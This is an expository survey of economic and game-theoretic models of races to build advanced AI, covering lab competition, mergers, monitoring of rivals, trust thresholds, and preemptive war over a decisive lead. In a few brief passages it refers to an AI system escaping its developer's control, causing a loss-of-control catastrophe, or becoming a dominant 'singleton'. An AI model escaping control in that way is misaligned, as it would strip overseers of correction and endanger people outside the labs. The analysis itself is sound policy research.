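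Even in this model, extra teams reduce the risk if capability matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability. With µ = 6 and *e* = 0.5, the formulas give a risk of 2.1% for two teams and 0.5% for five. Only weak teams cut corners in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against more opponents.

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that encouraging groups to merge is the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams. They treat a merger as removing one team with a randomly drawn capability, but in practice the effect would depend on which teams merged. Suppose three teams have capabilities of 1, 0.8 and 0.5, everyone knows this, and enmity is 1. The leader's safety equals its lead of 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80%. If the leader merges with the second team, its lead grows to at least 0.5 and the chance of disaster falls to 50% or less. If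 the second and third teams merge instead, with a combined capability of 0.9, the lead shrinks to 0.1 and the chance of disaster rises to 90%.

The field may stay small without any policy. *The race for an artificial general intelligence* (Naudé and Dimitri, 2019) models an all-pay contest, in which every entrant pays for its research but only the winner collects the prize. Only the most competitive teams find it worth entering, so Naudé and Dimitri expect there will never be very many. If they are right, the practical choice is between a handful of developers and one or two.

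### When firms have limited resources

In the model above, precautions slow a team down but don't use up a budget. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, give each firm limited resources to divide between speed and safety. Spending on speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while spending on safety lowers the chance of doom but delays AGI. If the industry's total resources stay the same but more firms share them, the firms together spend more on speed and less on safety, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

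In the model, firms also expect to gain from achieving AGI only if the market is below a critical size. Above that size they expect to lose, but they race anyway. In an account published by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the authors work, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it took part, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win.

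This is similar to Tan's suicide region, where states also race at an expected loss. Tan takes the chance of disaster at the time of the decision as given, whereas here the number of firms helps determine it. If winning is again worth 1 and disaster is worth −9, the break-even risk is still 10%. Suppose the risk is 6% with two firms, 9% with three and 12% with four. The fourth firm would then turn the race from an expected gain into an expected loss for every firm.

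The critical size also determines whether limiting resources such as computing power helps. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also makes AGI safer if the industry is below the critical size, because firms can then put more into safety as well as speed, but more dangerous if the industry is above it. A limit on chips might therefore make AGI more dangerous in an industry with two or three firms, although it would still delay it. Dziuda suggests combining a limit on the number of competitors with support for those that remain.

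A cautious public project could also help, according to UChicago Harris, by providing a safer route to AGI and leading private firms to be more careful. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, it would be just one more team. Unlike the teams in that model, it would put safety ahead of speed, so its value depends on whether a government would keep to that aim once a foreign rival came close.

### Why each lab races

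*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much each motive contributes to the race. The model covers a "takeoff" period, which begins when AI can automate the engineering of machine-learning systems and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three labs chooses a constant share of its computing power to devote to research into more capable AI. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. A slower lab has more time to learn about safety before it reaches each new level of capability. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. If no catastrophe occurs, one lab wins a commercial prize, and a head start improves a lab's odds of winning it.

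The hazard rate is the chance per month of a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. Adding it up over the whole period gives the cumulative hazard, *H*, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*), where e is the mathematical constant. Gan works out how far one more month of delay must reduce *H* before a lab will accept it. This hurdle is

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

where *N* is the number of labs, *r* is the monthly discount rate (how much less a payoff is worth if it comes a month later), κ is the effect of a head start on the odds, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. With *N* = 3, *r* = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the hurdle is about 8.3%, meaning that a month's delay must reduce *H* by 0.083. It has three parts:

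- 0.25% comes from discounting.
- 0.5% comes from the hazard externality, because each lab counts only a third of the hazard that its speed adds.
- 7.5% comes from the contest for the prize.

A common rule that set the same research share for all three labs would have a hurdle of only 0.25%. It would take the whole hazard into account, and delaying everyone equally would not change who wins. The outcomes are very different:

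| | Computing power for research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two racing labs | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three labs, with no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Three labs under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

These are illustrations, not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that the three labs spend 50% on research, and chooses κ to produce that result. The table therefore shows what would follow if labs were racing this hard, but it isn't evidence that they are.

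The contest's share of the risk also depends on which force Gan removes first. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, but removing it after the hazard externality closes only 39%. The two forces multiply each other, so neither has a fixed share. When Gan assumes a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed instead of 75%, the contest's average share over the two orders falls from 65% to 44%.

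Going from three labs to two lowers the risk from 75% to 53%, while a common rule for all three lowers it to 6%. Even if the rule could delay the end of takeoff by at most 12 months, the risk would be 47%. In this model, changing what the labs compete over therefore lowers the risk more than removing one of them. If only one lab adopts the common rule's pace, its rivals cut their research share from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls only to 57%.

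Labs would also move at the same pace as under the common rule if they all published their capability findings immediately. No lab could then get ahead, and each lab's research would add to a hazard that it bears in full. Gan notes that in practice labs publish late and leave things out, and that foreign rivals can also read what they publish. The model also covers only catastrophes in which developers lose control, so it leaves out the risk of misuse by others.

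Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026. The companies voluntarily committed to internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord sets no limit on speed, so the hurdle stays at 8.3% and the race doesn't slow down.

The accord could still reduce the risk if it led to more safety work. If every lab raised its safety share from 5% to 25% and put the rest into research, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. Removing one of the three labs would reduce the risk by about as much, but the same 25% safety share under a common rule would bring it down to 4%. The model probably exaggerates how much faster the labs would race, because it leaves them no computing power for customers, and it doesn't count the lost revenue.

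### What the models assume about a lone developer

For a single lab (*N* = 1), Gan's formula gives a hurdle of 0.25%, the same as under the common rule, so the lab would take 69 months and run a 6% risk. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a lone team wins whatever its score, so it takes every precaution and the chance of disaster is zero. Both results follow from the assumption that rivals are the main or only reason to cut safety.

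A lone developer might also hurry because it needs revenue, because its leaders want to see the results in their lifetimes, or because it thinks its system is safer than it is. Impatience alone could raise the risk. Gan uses a discount rate of 3% a year. At 9%, a lone lab would have a hurdle of 0.75%, the same as three labs with no prize for speed, and would run the same 12% risk. At 33%, the risk would also be 33%. Danger may increase impatience. Tan cites a 2025 paper by Growiec and Prettner, which found that people discount the future more when existential risk is higher, and so invest less in reducing it. This would affect a lone developer as well as a racing one.

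The payoffs also leave out what the winner does with its power. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a safe win is worth 1 to the winner whether it shares the benefits or rules everyone else. The model represents the losers' fear of the winner only through their enmity, which disappears by definition when all the teams merge. People who never belonged to a team have no payoff. So however likely a lone winner is to abuse its power, that risk can't count against a merger in this model.

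Gan says that his common rule is not the best outcome for society, because it reflects only what the labs stand to lose. A lone lab would also consider only its own potential losses, like the lone builder in the earlier example with a bystander.

### The case for competition

Competition policy starts from the opposite concern, that a few large firms will charge too much and keep others out. Its models can be as incomplete as the race models. For example, *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) defines welfare as consumers' benefits plus the industry's profits. This measure doesn't directly include the harm accidents do to consumers.

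A textbook example shows what a monopoly costs. Suppose the price buyers will pay starts at 10 and falls by 1 with each unit sold, and each unit costs 2 to supply. If three firms choose their output independently, the price is 4, buyers gain 18 and the firms earn 12 between them. A monopolist charges 6, buyers gain 8 and the monopolist earns 16. Buyers lose 10 under the monopoly while profit rises by only 4, a net loss of 6.

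Whether the merger is worth that cost depends almost entirely on how it affects the risk of disaster. If the monopoly lasts ten years, the total loss is 60. If a disaster would cause a loss of 30,000, equal to a thousand years of the three-firm market's benefits, the merger is worthwhile as long as it lowers the chance of disaster by more than 0.2 percentage points. Anyone who accepts the race models will think a reduction of this size easy to achieve, but someone who doubts that a merger would reduce the risk at all has no reason to accept the higher prices.

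Incumbents' extra profits are a more serious problem. They give a firm a reason to exaggerate the danger so that regulators keep newcomers out, which is the suspicion behind Sacks's charge of regulatory capture. In the UChicago Harris account, Bueno de Mesquita offers another explanation, that firms may want common rules because the rules relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety. Leading firms would ask for regulation under either explanation, so the request alone doesn't show which is right.

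Larger profits could also make the remaining firms race harder. If three labs merged into two and the prize became so large that nothing else mattered to them (π = 1), Gan's formula would give a hurdle of 8.0%, almost the same as the 8.3% for three labs. How hard firms race depends largely on how long a winner could keep its profits. A RAND report on AGI and economic dominance contrasts the view that rivals will imitate and catch up, as they have with earlier technologies, with the view that AGI might let a leader stay ahead permanently. If rivals catch up quickly, firms have less profit to protect and less reason to race.

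A merger would also reduce independent scrutiny. When there are several developers, researchers at one can test another's claims, employees who object to their company's practices can find work elsewhere, and regulators can compare the developers' methods. The model by Armstrong and colleagues can't account for this benefit because each team in it knows exactly how safe its system is.

Competition can reward safety. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that fierce competition should lead firms to invest considerably in preventing many types of accident, because safety is hard to separate from product quality. But it says the pressure to win the market quickly leads firms to neglect catastrophic risks, and it cites reports that leading firms have rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities. This evidence is anecdotal, but it makes sense to distinguish catastrophes from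 ordinary accidents, because customers can leave a developer whose AI system makes mistakes, while the victims of a catastrophe may not be its customers.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites social media, where competition has not prevented the spread of addictive content and recommendation algorithms that the paper considers harmful to society. This is a good reason not to rely on the market for safety, but it doesn't support merging developers, because a single social network that sold advertising would also profit from keeping people on it.

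The best reply to the competition objection is that a common rule doesn't require a merger. Several labs can keep competing on price and service while the rule limits how fast they develop new capabilities. Gan distinguishes such a rule from an agreement on prices or output. He notes that US Justice Department guidance applies a "rule of reason" to qualifying joint ventures and work on standards, weighing their benefits against the harm to competition. He doesn't claim that an exemption from competition law would be harmless.

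Customers would still give something up for the extra safety. A common rule would free computing power to serve them, but they would wait longer for better models. In a companion paper, Gan (2026), *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, a single lab under a regulator can instead move computing power from serving customers to safety. Doing so early in takeoff lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% in a less dangerous case, without delaying any new capability.

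A common rule would also leave each lab with a reason to cheat, since secretly speeding up would improve its odds of winning the prize. A merger would remove that problem among the labs that joined, but someone outside the merged lab would still have to check how safe its work was.

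## Races that unfold over time: what monitoring and trust change

The longer a lab can speed up without its rivals noticing, the more it gains by cheating on an agreement. Most of the models so far can't represent this, because each player chooses once and can't respond to the others. Two papers by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh model firms that watch each other and respond as the race goes on. In one, a firm that stops can never start again. In the other, a firm can pause and resume, and faster monitoring is more reliably useful.

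### When stopping is final

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms, each advancing its technology at a constant speed until it stops. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. The hazard rate of a disaster depends only on the more advanced technology. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, but if both firms stop before one occurs, the danger ends and they keep earning from what they have already built.

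A firm goes on a little longer as long as doing so would raise its profit at a rate higher than the hazard rate.

Suppose the two firms share a market of fixed size. A firm with technology *x* and a rival at *y* gets a share of e^(*x*)/(e^(*x*) + e^(*y*)), which is a logit share with a slope of 1. A firm that advances while its rival stands still then raises its profit at a rate equal to the rival's share. The rate is 0.5 when the firms are level and lower for a firm that is ahead, because that firm has fewer customers left to win. Suppose also that the hazard rate is 0.1*t*, where *t* is the level of the leading technology.

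Fudenberg and Koh prove that the race can't go further than a firm would take it if it always believed, mistakenly, that its rival was about to stop. Such a firm treats its rival's technology as frozen, so it keeps overestimating what it will gain by going on. In the example, the gain for two firms that are level is 0.5, and the hazard rate reaches 0.5 at *t* = 5. A firm that stops at 5 knows that its rival will see this and stop too, because going on alone is no longer worth the risk. So neither firm has a reason to go past 5.

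The lower limit comes from the case of a monopolist, the paper's term for a firm whose rival never moves past the starting point. The monopolist's gain from going on is 1/(e^(*t*) + 1), which falls to the hazard rate when *t* is about 1.6. Whichever firm stops last has at least as strong a reason to go on as the monopolist, because it can win more customers from a more advanced rival. The race therefore always reaches at least *t* = 1.6.

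Within these limits, the chance of disaster could be about 12%, if the race ends at 1.6, or 71%, if it ends at 5. The firms gain nothing by running this risk, because the market doesn't grow. If both had stopped at the start, each would have safely had half of it.

The firms don't stop early, because each would rather the other stopped first. If one firm stops at 2, the other carries on to about 2.9 and leaves the first with 29% of the market. In every equilibrium, the firms either stop at different times before the upper limit or stop together when they reach it. The limit also rises when a small lead wins more customers. With a slope of 2 instead of 1, the limit would be 10.

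The paper's monopolist still has a rival to take customers from, so it is not a single holder. In this example, one owner of both firms would gain nothing by developing the technology and so would never begin. If the technology made the whole market grow, the owner would develop it until the hazard rate caught up with that growth.

The result also depends on the danger ending when the firms stop. Fudenberg and Koh consider a variation in which the hazard stays at the level it has reached. A firm then stops only if its profit growth is below λ′/(*r* + λ), where λ is the hazard rate, λ′ is how fast it is rising and *r* is the discount rate. Suppose λ′ is 0.1 and *r* is 0.05. At a hazard of 0.1, the threshold is 0.67, and two level firms with profit growth of 0.5 would stop. At a hazard of 0.2, the threshold is 0.4, and they would carry on. Firms already facing a high risk have less future profit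 to protect, so a greater danger can prolong the race.

### Slow news and untrustworthy rivals

So far, each firm has known immediately when the other stopped. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that a firm learns this only after a random delay. While a firm that has stopped waits for its rival to notice, its own technology doesn't advance, the rival takes more of its profit, and the danger continues.

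In their illustration, a firm's progress raises its own profit at a rate of 0.5 per period and lowers its rival's at a rate of 0.25. The hazard rate is 1 and the discount rate is 0.1. The danger is so great that both firms would do best to stop immediately. As multiples of a firm's current profit, its expected payoffs are:

- 10 if both stop now
- 1.176 if both race forever
- 0.741 if it stops and its rival never does

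If news that one firm has stopped takes more than 15 periods on average to reach the other, a firm does worse by stopping first than by racing, even if it is sure that its rival would stop on hearing the news. Racing forever is then an equilibrium, although it makes disaster certain. With a shorter delay, the race stops in every equilibrium, but each firm would rather stop second. At an average delay of 2 periods, a firm's payoff is 3.243 if it stops first and 5.455 if its rival has already stopped and it races until it finds out. Each firm may therefore wait for the other to stop first, but not for long if the delay is short, because it then gains little by stopping second.

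Trust, the probability a firm gives to its rival being rational, matters more than delay. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm may be facing a "crazy" rival that will never stop.

Suppose the firms have agreed to stop today and the average delay is 2 periods. A cautious firm could break the agreement and race until it learns that its rival has stopped. This lowers its payoff by 4.545 (from 10 to 5.455) if the rival is rational, and raises it by 0.436 (from 0.741 to 1.176) if the rival is crazy. Keeping the agreement is better only if trust is at least 8.7%.

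Stopping first, without an agreement, takes more trust. Compared with racing forever, a firm gains 2.067 if its rival is rational and loses 0.436 if it is crazy, so it needs trust of at least 17.4%. The two thresholds create three zones:

- With trust below 8.7%, neither firm stops in any equilibrium, and disaster is certain.
- Between 8.7% and 17.4%, rational firms may stop together at once or race forever, and both outcomes are equilibria.
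- Above 17.4%, two rational firms are unlikely to race forever. The paper puts an upper limit on the probability, which is 4.4% when trust is 50%.

These thresholds are low only because stopping together is worth more than eight times as much as racing. In a less dangerous race, firms would need more trust.

Faster detection has opposite effects on the two thresholds:

| Average delay in periods | 4 | 2 | 0.5 |
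|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from stopping first, if the rival is rational | 2.2 | 3.2 | 6.3 |
| Payoff from waiting to see a rational rival stop | 4.1 | 5.5 | 8.1 |
| Trust needed to keep an agreement to stop together | 6.9% | 8.7% | 18.5% |
| Trust needed to stop first | 30.1% | 17.4% | 7.9% |

When firms can quickly learn whether a rival has stopped, a firm that stops first doesn't have to wait long for the other to follow. But a firm also loses little by breaking an agreement to stop and waiting for proof that its rival has kept it, and if both firms reason this way, neither stops.

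Consider two firms whose trust in each other is 8.3%. When news takes an average of 4 periods to arrive, they can agree to stop together. If better monitoring cuts the delay below about 2.3 periods, that agreement fails, and stopping first isn't worthwhile until the delay falls below about 0.56 periods. Even with instant news, the paper shows only that the chance of two rational firms racing forever is at most about 30%. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore do harm, and fast monitoring can't fully make up for a lack of trust.

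### When firms can pause and resume

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let each firm choose any speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full racing) and change it at any time. Safety advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. A hazard arises only when the leading firm's capability exceeds the level safety work has reached, and it may grow as that gap widens. Pacing means advancing at speed *g*, in step with safety.

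At full speed, a firm's progress raises its own profit at a rate α and lowers its rival's at a smaller rate β. If both firms race, each one's profit grows at α − β. If both pace, it grows at only *g*(α − β). Suppose two firms start level with each other and with safety, and the hazard above safety is a constant λ. As multiples of a firm's current yearly profit, the two policies are worth:

- 1/(*r* − *g*(α − β)) if both pace forever
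- 1/(*r* + λ − (α − β)) if both race forever

The hazard adds to the discount rate because the firm may not survive to earn later profits. Pacing is worth at least as much as racing if the denominator in its value is no larger than the one for racing, which simplifies to λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β). If the hazard grows during the race, the same condition applies to the effective hazard, the constant rate that would give racing the same value as the growing hazard does.

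Suppose *g* = 0.5, α = 0.3, β = 0.2 and *r* = 0.2, all per year. The condition then requires an effective hazard of at least 5% a year. At exactly 5%, both policies are worth about 6.7 years of current profit. Pacing lowers each firm's growth by 15 percentage points because its own progress slows, but raises it by 10 because its rival's progress slows too.

This condition determines which policy the firms would choose together. Unlike players in a prisoner's dilemma, each firm would also keep to that policy out of self-interest, at the same 5% threshold, because rivals see each other's capability immediately. A firm that starts to race provokes its rival into racing too, so it can't expect anything better than a joint race.

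It takes a much higher hazard to rule out racing as an equilibrium. Consider a firm that is ahead of a rival that always races. If it slows to the speed of safety, it gives up (1 − *g*)α of growth, or 15% a year, and avoids the hazard for as long as it stays ahead. Its rival's behaviour is the same in either case, so β drops out. Slowing down alone is worthwhile only if the hazard is above 15%. Fudenberg and Koh concentrate on strategies that depend only on the current levels of capability and safety, and find three regions, which in this example are:

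- Below 5% a year, racing is an equilibrium, and firms that start level with safety never pace forever.
- From 5% to 15%, pacing and racing are both equilibria.
- Above 15%, pacing is an equilibrium, but racing whatever the circumstances is not.

The lowest region is a Deadlock. At a hazard of 4% a year, both firms prefer the race even though the chance of disaster over ten years is 33%. The middle region has the two equilibria of a stag hunt. The prisoner's dilemma disappears because neither firm can get ahead before the other responds.

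Faster safety work makes pacing easier because the firms don't have to slow down as much. If *g* were 0.8, the two thresholds would fall to 2% and 6%. But safety in this model improves by itself and costs the firms nothing, so the model leaves out the choice between spending on speed and spending on safety.

Timing also matters, because if the firms are already ahead of safety, a pause doesn't end the danger until safety catches up. With a hazard of 8% in the example, two level firms will pause only if the wait is shorter than about 1.6 years. If the wait is longer, they keep racing, although they would have paced forever if they had started sooner.

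Cooperation between the firms doesn't always make everyone else safer. Fudenberg and Koh show that when *r* + λ is less than α, as it is here with an 8% hazard, both firms can earn more than they would by pacing if their strategies also depend on past conduct. They take turns developing beyond the safety level, and each tolerates the other's turn because it will get its own later. This exposes people outside the firms to a risk that pacing would have avoided.

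### Hidden capabilities

Companies usually test and use a model internally before they release it. In another version of the game in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, rivals see a firm's progress only after a lag, when it deploys the model. A firm that cheats can race during the lag before its rival responds, and it keeps the lead it has built. The rival's threat to race still limits the gain, but a long enough lag makes cheating worthwhile.

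With the same figures and a constant hazard, the paper's formulas give these limits:

| Hazard per year | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| 4% | none |
| 6% | 0.7 years |
| 8% | 2.2 years |
| 12% | 6.8 years |
| 15% or more | any |

At 8%, a lag of three years would bring back the trap, in which both firms prefer to pace together but each would secretly race. At 15% or more, a firm would rather keep to the speed of safety even if its rival never punished it for racing. However, joint racing remains an equilibrium at every lag, because a firm that is level with a racing rival can't lower the risk by slowing down alone.

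Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for example through an embedded evaluator such as METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. This supports the first step of Amodei's plan. If anything, the model understates the case for that step, because it leaves out the harm an internal system could do before deployment if it escaped its developer's control or staff misused it.

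### Short races and long ones

The firms in these two papers calculate the best response to every situation. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, instead use evolutionary game theory, in which players tend to copy whoever is doing well. Their developers need a given number of rounds to reach supremacy in some field of AI. They share a small benefit in each round, and there is a large prize at the end. Playing safe lowers a developer's payoff in each round. Unsafe developers avoid this loss and work *s* times as fast, but they risk losing everything they have earned. The probability of that loss is *p* for developers who are never safe. Some developers always play safe, some never do, and some begin safely and then copy their opponent's last move.

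In a short race, only the final prize matters. Two unsafe developers reach it *s* times as fast as two safe ones, so they would earn *s* times as much per round, but they keep the prize only with probability 1 − *p*. Safety is therefore better for both when *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*. But safe developers also meet unsafe ones, who beat them and take the whole prize, so safety spreads by imitation only when *p* is above a higher threshold, 1 − 1/(3*s*).

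If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%. Above 78%, developers choose safety without being told to. Between 33% and 78%, they would all do better if they were all safe, but unsafe conduct spreads, so Han and colleagues recommend regulation. Below 33%, Han and colleagues say regulation would do harm, because developers gain more from speed than they lose through setbacks. With more than two developers, the middle range grows and the top range, where safety spreads without regulation, disappears.

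In a long race, the prize is so distant that the benefit in each round matters more. Han and colleagues include a chance that an unsafe developer is caught and loses that round's benefit. In one example, developers share a benefit of 4 per round, safety costs 1, the chance of being caught is 50% and *p* is 20%. Two safe developers get 1 each per round and two unsafe ones get 1.2. But when a safe developer meets an unsafe one, the safe developer gets 1.8 and the unsafe one 0.96, so safety spreads. Without monitoring, unsafe conduct would spread and give each developer 1.6. Han and colleagues conclude that in such cases regulators should encourage risk-taking and monitor less.

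That conclusion depends on whose losses count. Han and colleagues measure social welfare by the developers' average payoff. They also consider setbacks that harm every developer in the race and find the same thresholds for short races, but they still assign no payoff to people outside the race. Leaving those people out may be reasonable for a product whose failure ruins its maker, but not for a disaster that kills bystanders.

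The length of the race still matters. In a short race, losing one round's benefit hardly affects a developer that expects a huge prize at the end. If supremacy is close, a regulator would need a penalty that reduced the prize itself, or the power to stop the work.

### Knowing how close the rival is

Monitoring can also reveal how capable each side is before the sides decide how careful to be. Armstrong and colleagues found that this knowledge can make a race more dangerous. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager show in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023) that the result depends on how much luck affects who wins.

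Their model has two states, and each state's performance is again its capability minus its safety. A state whose performance leads by *k* has a 1/(1 + e^(−*mk*)) chance of winning, where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. A state with a lead of 0.1 wins 60% of the time when *m* is 4, and 88% when *m* is 20. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, any lead guarantees a win, which corresponds to an infinite *m*.

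Suppose both states know each other's capability and enmity is 1. Solving the model for two cases gives these chances of disaster:

| | *m* = 4 | *m* = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal capability | 50% | 90% |
| One state ahead by 1 | 15% | 14% |

A lead of 1 lets the leader take every precaution and still match a rival that takes none. States compete less when they learn the gap is this large, but they take fewer precautions when they learn they are evenly matched, and far fewer if a tiny advantage would decide the race.

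Emery-Xu and colleagues compare races where every state's capability is public with races where each state knows only its own. Public knowledge is safer unless the race is highly decisive, because when luck plays a large part, the reassurance from a wide gap outweighs the danger from close contests. If states don't know even their own capability, they choose less safety when the race is more decisive. Emery-Xu and colleagues consider this an extreme case, since real states usually have some idea of how to build the technology.

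Decisiveness is hard to judge for AI. A race to build larger versions of known systems might be quite predictable, while a race that depends on an undiscovered method would leave more to luck. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in a dynamic model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, a wider gap between rivals lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a related paper by the same three, finds that a moderately hostile state that is behind won't use a risky technology unless it catches up.

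### Why the models disagree about transparency

In the models of Armstrong and Emery-Xu, each side chooses its level of safety only once. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, firms choose repeatedly, and they can respond to a breach of their agreement because they can see each other's capability. Knowing who is ahead can therefore set off a dangerous race in the first kind of model and help sustain an agreement in the second.

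The two papers by Fudenberg and Koh differ for another reason. If both firms in *Racing to Ruin* are certain that the other is rational, faster news helps there too. It does harm only when a firm suspects that its rival will never stop, because stopping is permanent and the firm would be left behind. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* has no such rivals, and a firm that finds that it alone has stopped can start again. Being able to resume might therefore make firms less tempted to wait for proof, but neither paper tests this with rivals that may never stop. Fudenberg and Koh also note that the upper limit in *Racing to Ruin* depends on stopping being permanent, and that threats to resume could carry a race past it.

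Han and colleagues treat monitoring as a penalty rather than a source of information for rivals. Monitoring can lower welfare in their model because they count only the developers' payoffs, which can be higher when everyone takes risks.

An outside evaluator working inside an AI company would have to decide what to publish. If it published a detailed ranking of unreleased models during an open race, two close rivals could learn that they are level just when each is deciding how much testing to skip. Rivals that have agreed to limit their pace, however, need some of the same information to know whether anyone has broken the agreement. An evaluator could limit the danger by reporting only whether each company is within the agreed limit, as long as the others believed the report and could respond to a breach.

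## Giving control to one actor: what happens before and after

An agreement between rivals lasts only if someone can respond to a breach. In the models of repeated races, the rivals enforce the agreement themselves by threatening to race again. The alternative is to make one actor so powerful that nobody else can gain by breaking the rules.

### The case for a single holder

Hobbes thought promises between equals were unreliable, because whoever keeps a bargain first has no assurance that the other will keep it afterwards. A sovereign removes this doubt by punishing anyone who breaks a bargain. The threat of punishment enforces cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma. It also assures each player in a stag hunt that the others will cooperate, since everyone knows that everyone else faces the same penalty.

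Hobbes expected his readers to fear the sovereign, and he replied that even a bad government is less miserable than civil war. He also argued that a monarch has a selfish reason to look after his subjects, because no king can be rich or secure if his people are poor and weak.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea a modern form in *What is a Singleton?* (2006). A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its own supremacy. It might be a world democracy, a dictatorship or a dominant AI, so it wouldn't necessarily rule well, but any of them could stop an arms race and police access to dangerous technology.

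A related argument concerns the leader of an ongoing race. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader can take every precaution once its lead is at least as large as its enmity with the runner-up. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar case for the United States in 2024. He wrote that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). He thought Washington could use part of its lead for safety work and then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

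No actor has sole control of powerful AI yet, and rivals can see when one is getting close to it. The case for a single holder would be strong if the only choice were between an endless race and a holder whose control was already secure.

### Why a rival might fight first

War is destructive, so two states should always be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why they sometimes fail to. One of his answers is the commitment problem. A state that is growing stronger can promise a fair division today, then demand more later, when its threats carry more weight. The declining state may therefore fight now, even if it doesn't expect to be attacked, to avoid the peace it would have to accept later.

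In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Robert Powell found this mechanism behind several explanations of war that scholars had treated separately. He argues that bargaining breaks down when power shifts so far and fast that the stronger side can't compensate the weaker one in time.

Suppose a leader is about to finish an AI system that would give it a decisive advantage, and a rival has to decide whether to attack first. Everything they could divide is worth 1, with 0.1 of that in the present and 0.9 in the future. If the rival attacks now, it has an even chance of winning everything and loses 0.1 to the war, so fighting is worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. If it waits, its chance of winning a later war falls to 15%. Fighting would then be worth only 0.15 − 0.1 = 0.05, and the leader would have no reason to offer it more than that.

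The leader could try to buy peace by giving up everything it has today. The rival would then get:

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.145

This is well below the 0.4 the rival can expect from fighting, so it attacks, even though both sides could do better. If the leader also guaranteed the rival a third of the future, the rival would get 0.4, and the leader would get 0.6 instead of the 0.4 it can expect from a war. The leader would be willing to make that promise now, but once it was dominant, it would prefer to give 0.05, and nobody could force it to give more.

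The rival would accept peace if its chance of winning were below 24.5%, because fighting would then be worth less than 0.145. Its choice would also depend on how sure it was that the lead would be decisive. If it expected to keep half of the future under a lead that was not decisive, it would fight when it put the chance of a decisive lead above 37%, even if the leader conceded everything today. If the leader offered only an equal split today, that threshold would fall to 25%.

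A larger lead lets the leader be more careful, but it also gives the rival less to gain by waiting. Each month the leader spends on safety is another month in which the rival can attack. This makes Aschenbrenner's plan harder to carry out.

### The Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap* applies similar reasoning to a US congressional commission's 2024 proposal for a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Katzke and Futerman grant two assumptions that advocates of such a race usually make: that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and put their own survival first.

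On those assumptions, a nuclear-armed rival would see an American project as a threat to its existence, because superintelligence might be able to disable its nuclear deterrent. The rival could decide that a limited cyber or conventional attack on data centres and chip factories was less dangerous than waiting. It would have to act before the project was finished, since afterwards it would have no way to resist.

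Katzke and Futerman consider three ways in which the United States might escape this danger, and find that each undermines the case for racing:

- China might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then it wouldn't be racing to build it.
- The United States might hide its progress, but a project of this size would be visible in its electricity use, its supply chains and the movements of its researchers.
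- China might hold back because it thought it could win the race itself, but the race would then be so close that the United States had no lead to spend on safety.

Espionage creates a similar dilemma. Successful spying lets rivals keep up by copying the project's results, but security good enough to stop it gives them more reason to attack.

The argument works only against people who accept both assumptions. Someone who expects superintelligence to bring a large but not decisive advantage can support a national project without contradiction. Governments may also fail to see the danger. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they doubt that either power would go to war with a nuclear-armed rival over research that looks harmless. They think war would be more likely if one side's AI systems were visibly and rapidly improving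 themselves. They point out that the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and that a state might do so again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. Complacency may therefore only postpone the danger until very little time is left to negotiate.

Katzke and Futerman favour a verified agreement not to build superintelligence. In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is at least an 11% chance that the other will too. They conclude that verification could be far from perfect and still be good enough.

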